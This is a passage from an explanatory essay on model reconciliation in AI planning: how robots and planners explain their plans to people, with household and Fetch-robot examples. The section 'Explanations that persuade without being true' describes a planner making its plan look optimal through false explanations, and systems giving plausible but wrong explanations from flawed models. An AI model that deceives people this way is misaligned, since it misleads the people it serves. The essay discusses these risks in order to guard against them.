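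This approach requires much less than merging complete causal models. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that even checking whether one expert's causal model can explain another's is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The approach also avoids the huge number of messages that agents in Nayebi's model might have to exchange to agree about every possible state.

Sometimes a person only needs to know which goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates the question into the planner's formal language. The planner finds the smallest set of goals to drop, and the language model replies that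 the parent would have to skip the match. The parent can then choose without knowing how the planner represents time.

When both partners act, agreeing on what actions do may not be enough. For example, two robots can agree about everything in a house and still both go to fetch the same cup. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI teams, lists four things that team members need to understand in the same way: the task, the equipment, each other's knowledge and skills, and who does what.

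Partners also need to share more if the plan may have to change. Someone who knows only that the Fetch robot must tuck its arm can approve the current plan, but if the arm later jams in the tucked position with the torso still raised, she won't realise that moving is dangerous. A short explanation therefore suits a single decision better than a long collaboration in changing conditions.

### Explanations that persuade without being true

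Model reconciliation is meant to make a plan look optimal to the person, and a false explanation can do that as well as a true one. Suppose the Fetch robot told her that it can only *put down* a block when its arm is tucked. She would expect the robot to tuck its arm at some point, and its plan would be optimal in her model. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude such explanations by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's model. They note that a planner could otherwise deceive people with explanations that contradict its own model.

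The rule doesn't help if the system's model is wrong. In the earlier example of the vents, the log made open vents look harmful because the gardener opened them only on hot days. A system that learned from this log might plan to keep the vents shut and explain that opening them makes plants wilt. This explanation is short, agrees with the system's model and makes the plan look optimal, but if Alice accepts it, her plants will wilt on the next hot day.

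The search-and-rescue experiment doesn't show whether people would notice such errors, because the robot's corrections were always accurate. Most participants said their trust in the robot had grown, but the experiment would have needed to include some false explanations to test whether that trust was justified.

Using Alice's own concepts also risks confirmation bias, because she may readily accept an explanation that fits what she already believes. Sreedharan and colleagues warn about this, and their probability threshold is meant to reduce it. But suppose the heater and a lamp share a fuse, Alice has no concept of a fuse, and the lamp is always on unless the fuse has blown. The lamp is on in every state where the heater works, so the system may explain that the heater failed because the lamp was off. The simplified probability calculation assumes that irrelevant concepts are no more common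 in states where the action works than in other states. The lamp violates this assumption, so more samples make the system more confident in the wrong explanation.

Alice can protect herself by testing explanations on cases the system didn't use to produce them, preferably by intervening. If she replaces the fuse and then switches off the lamp, the heater will keep running, and she will know the explanation was wrong.
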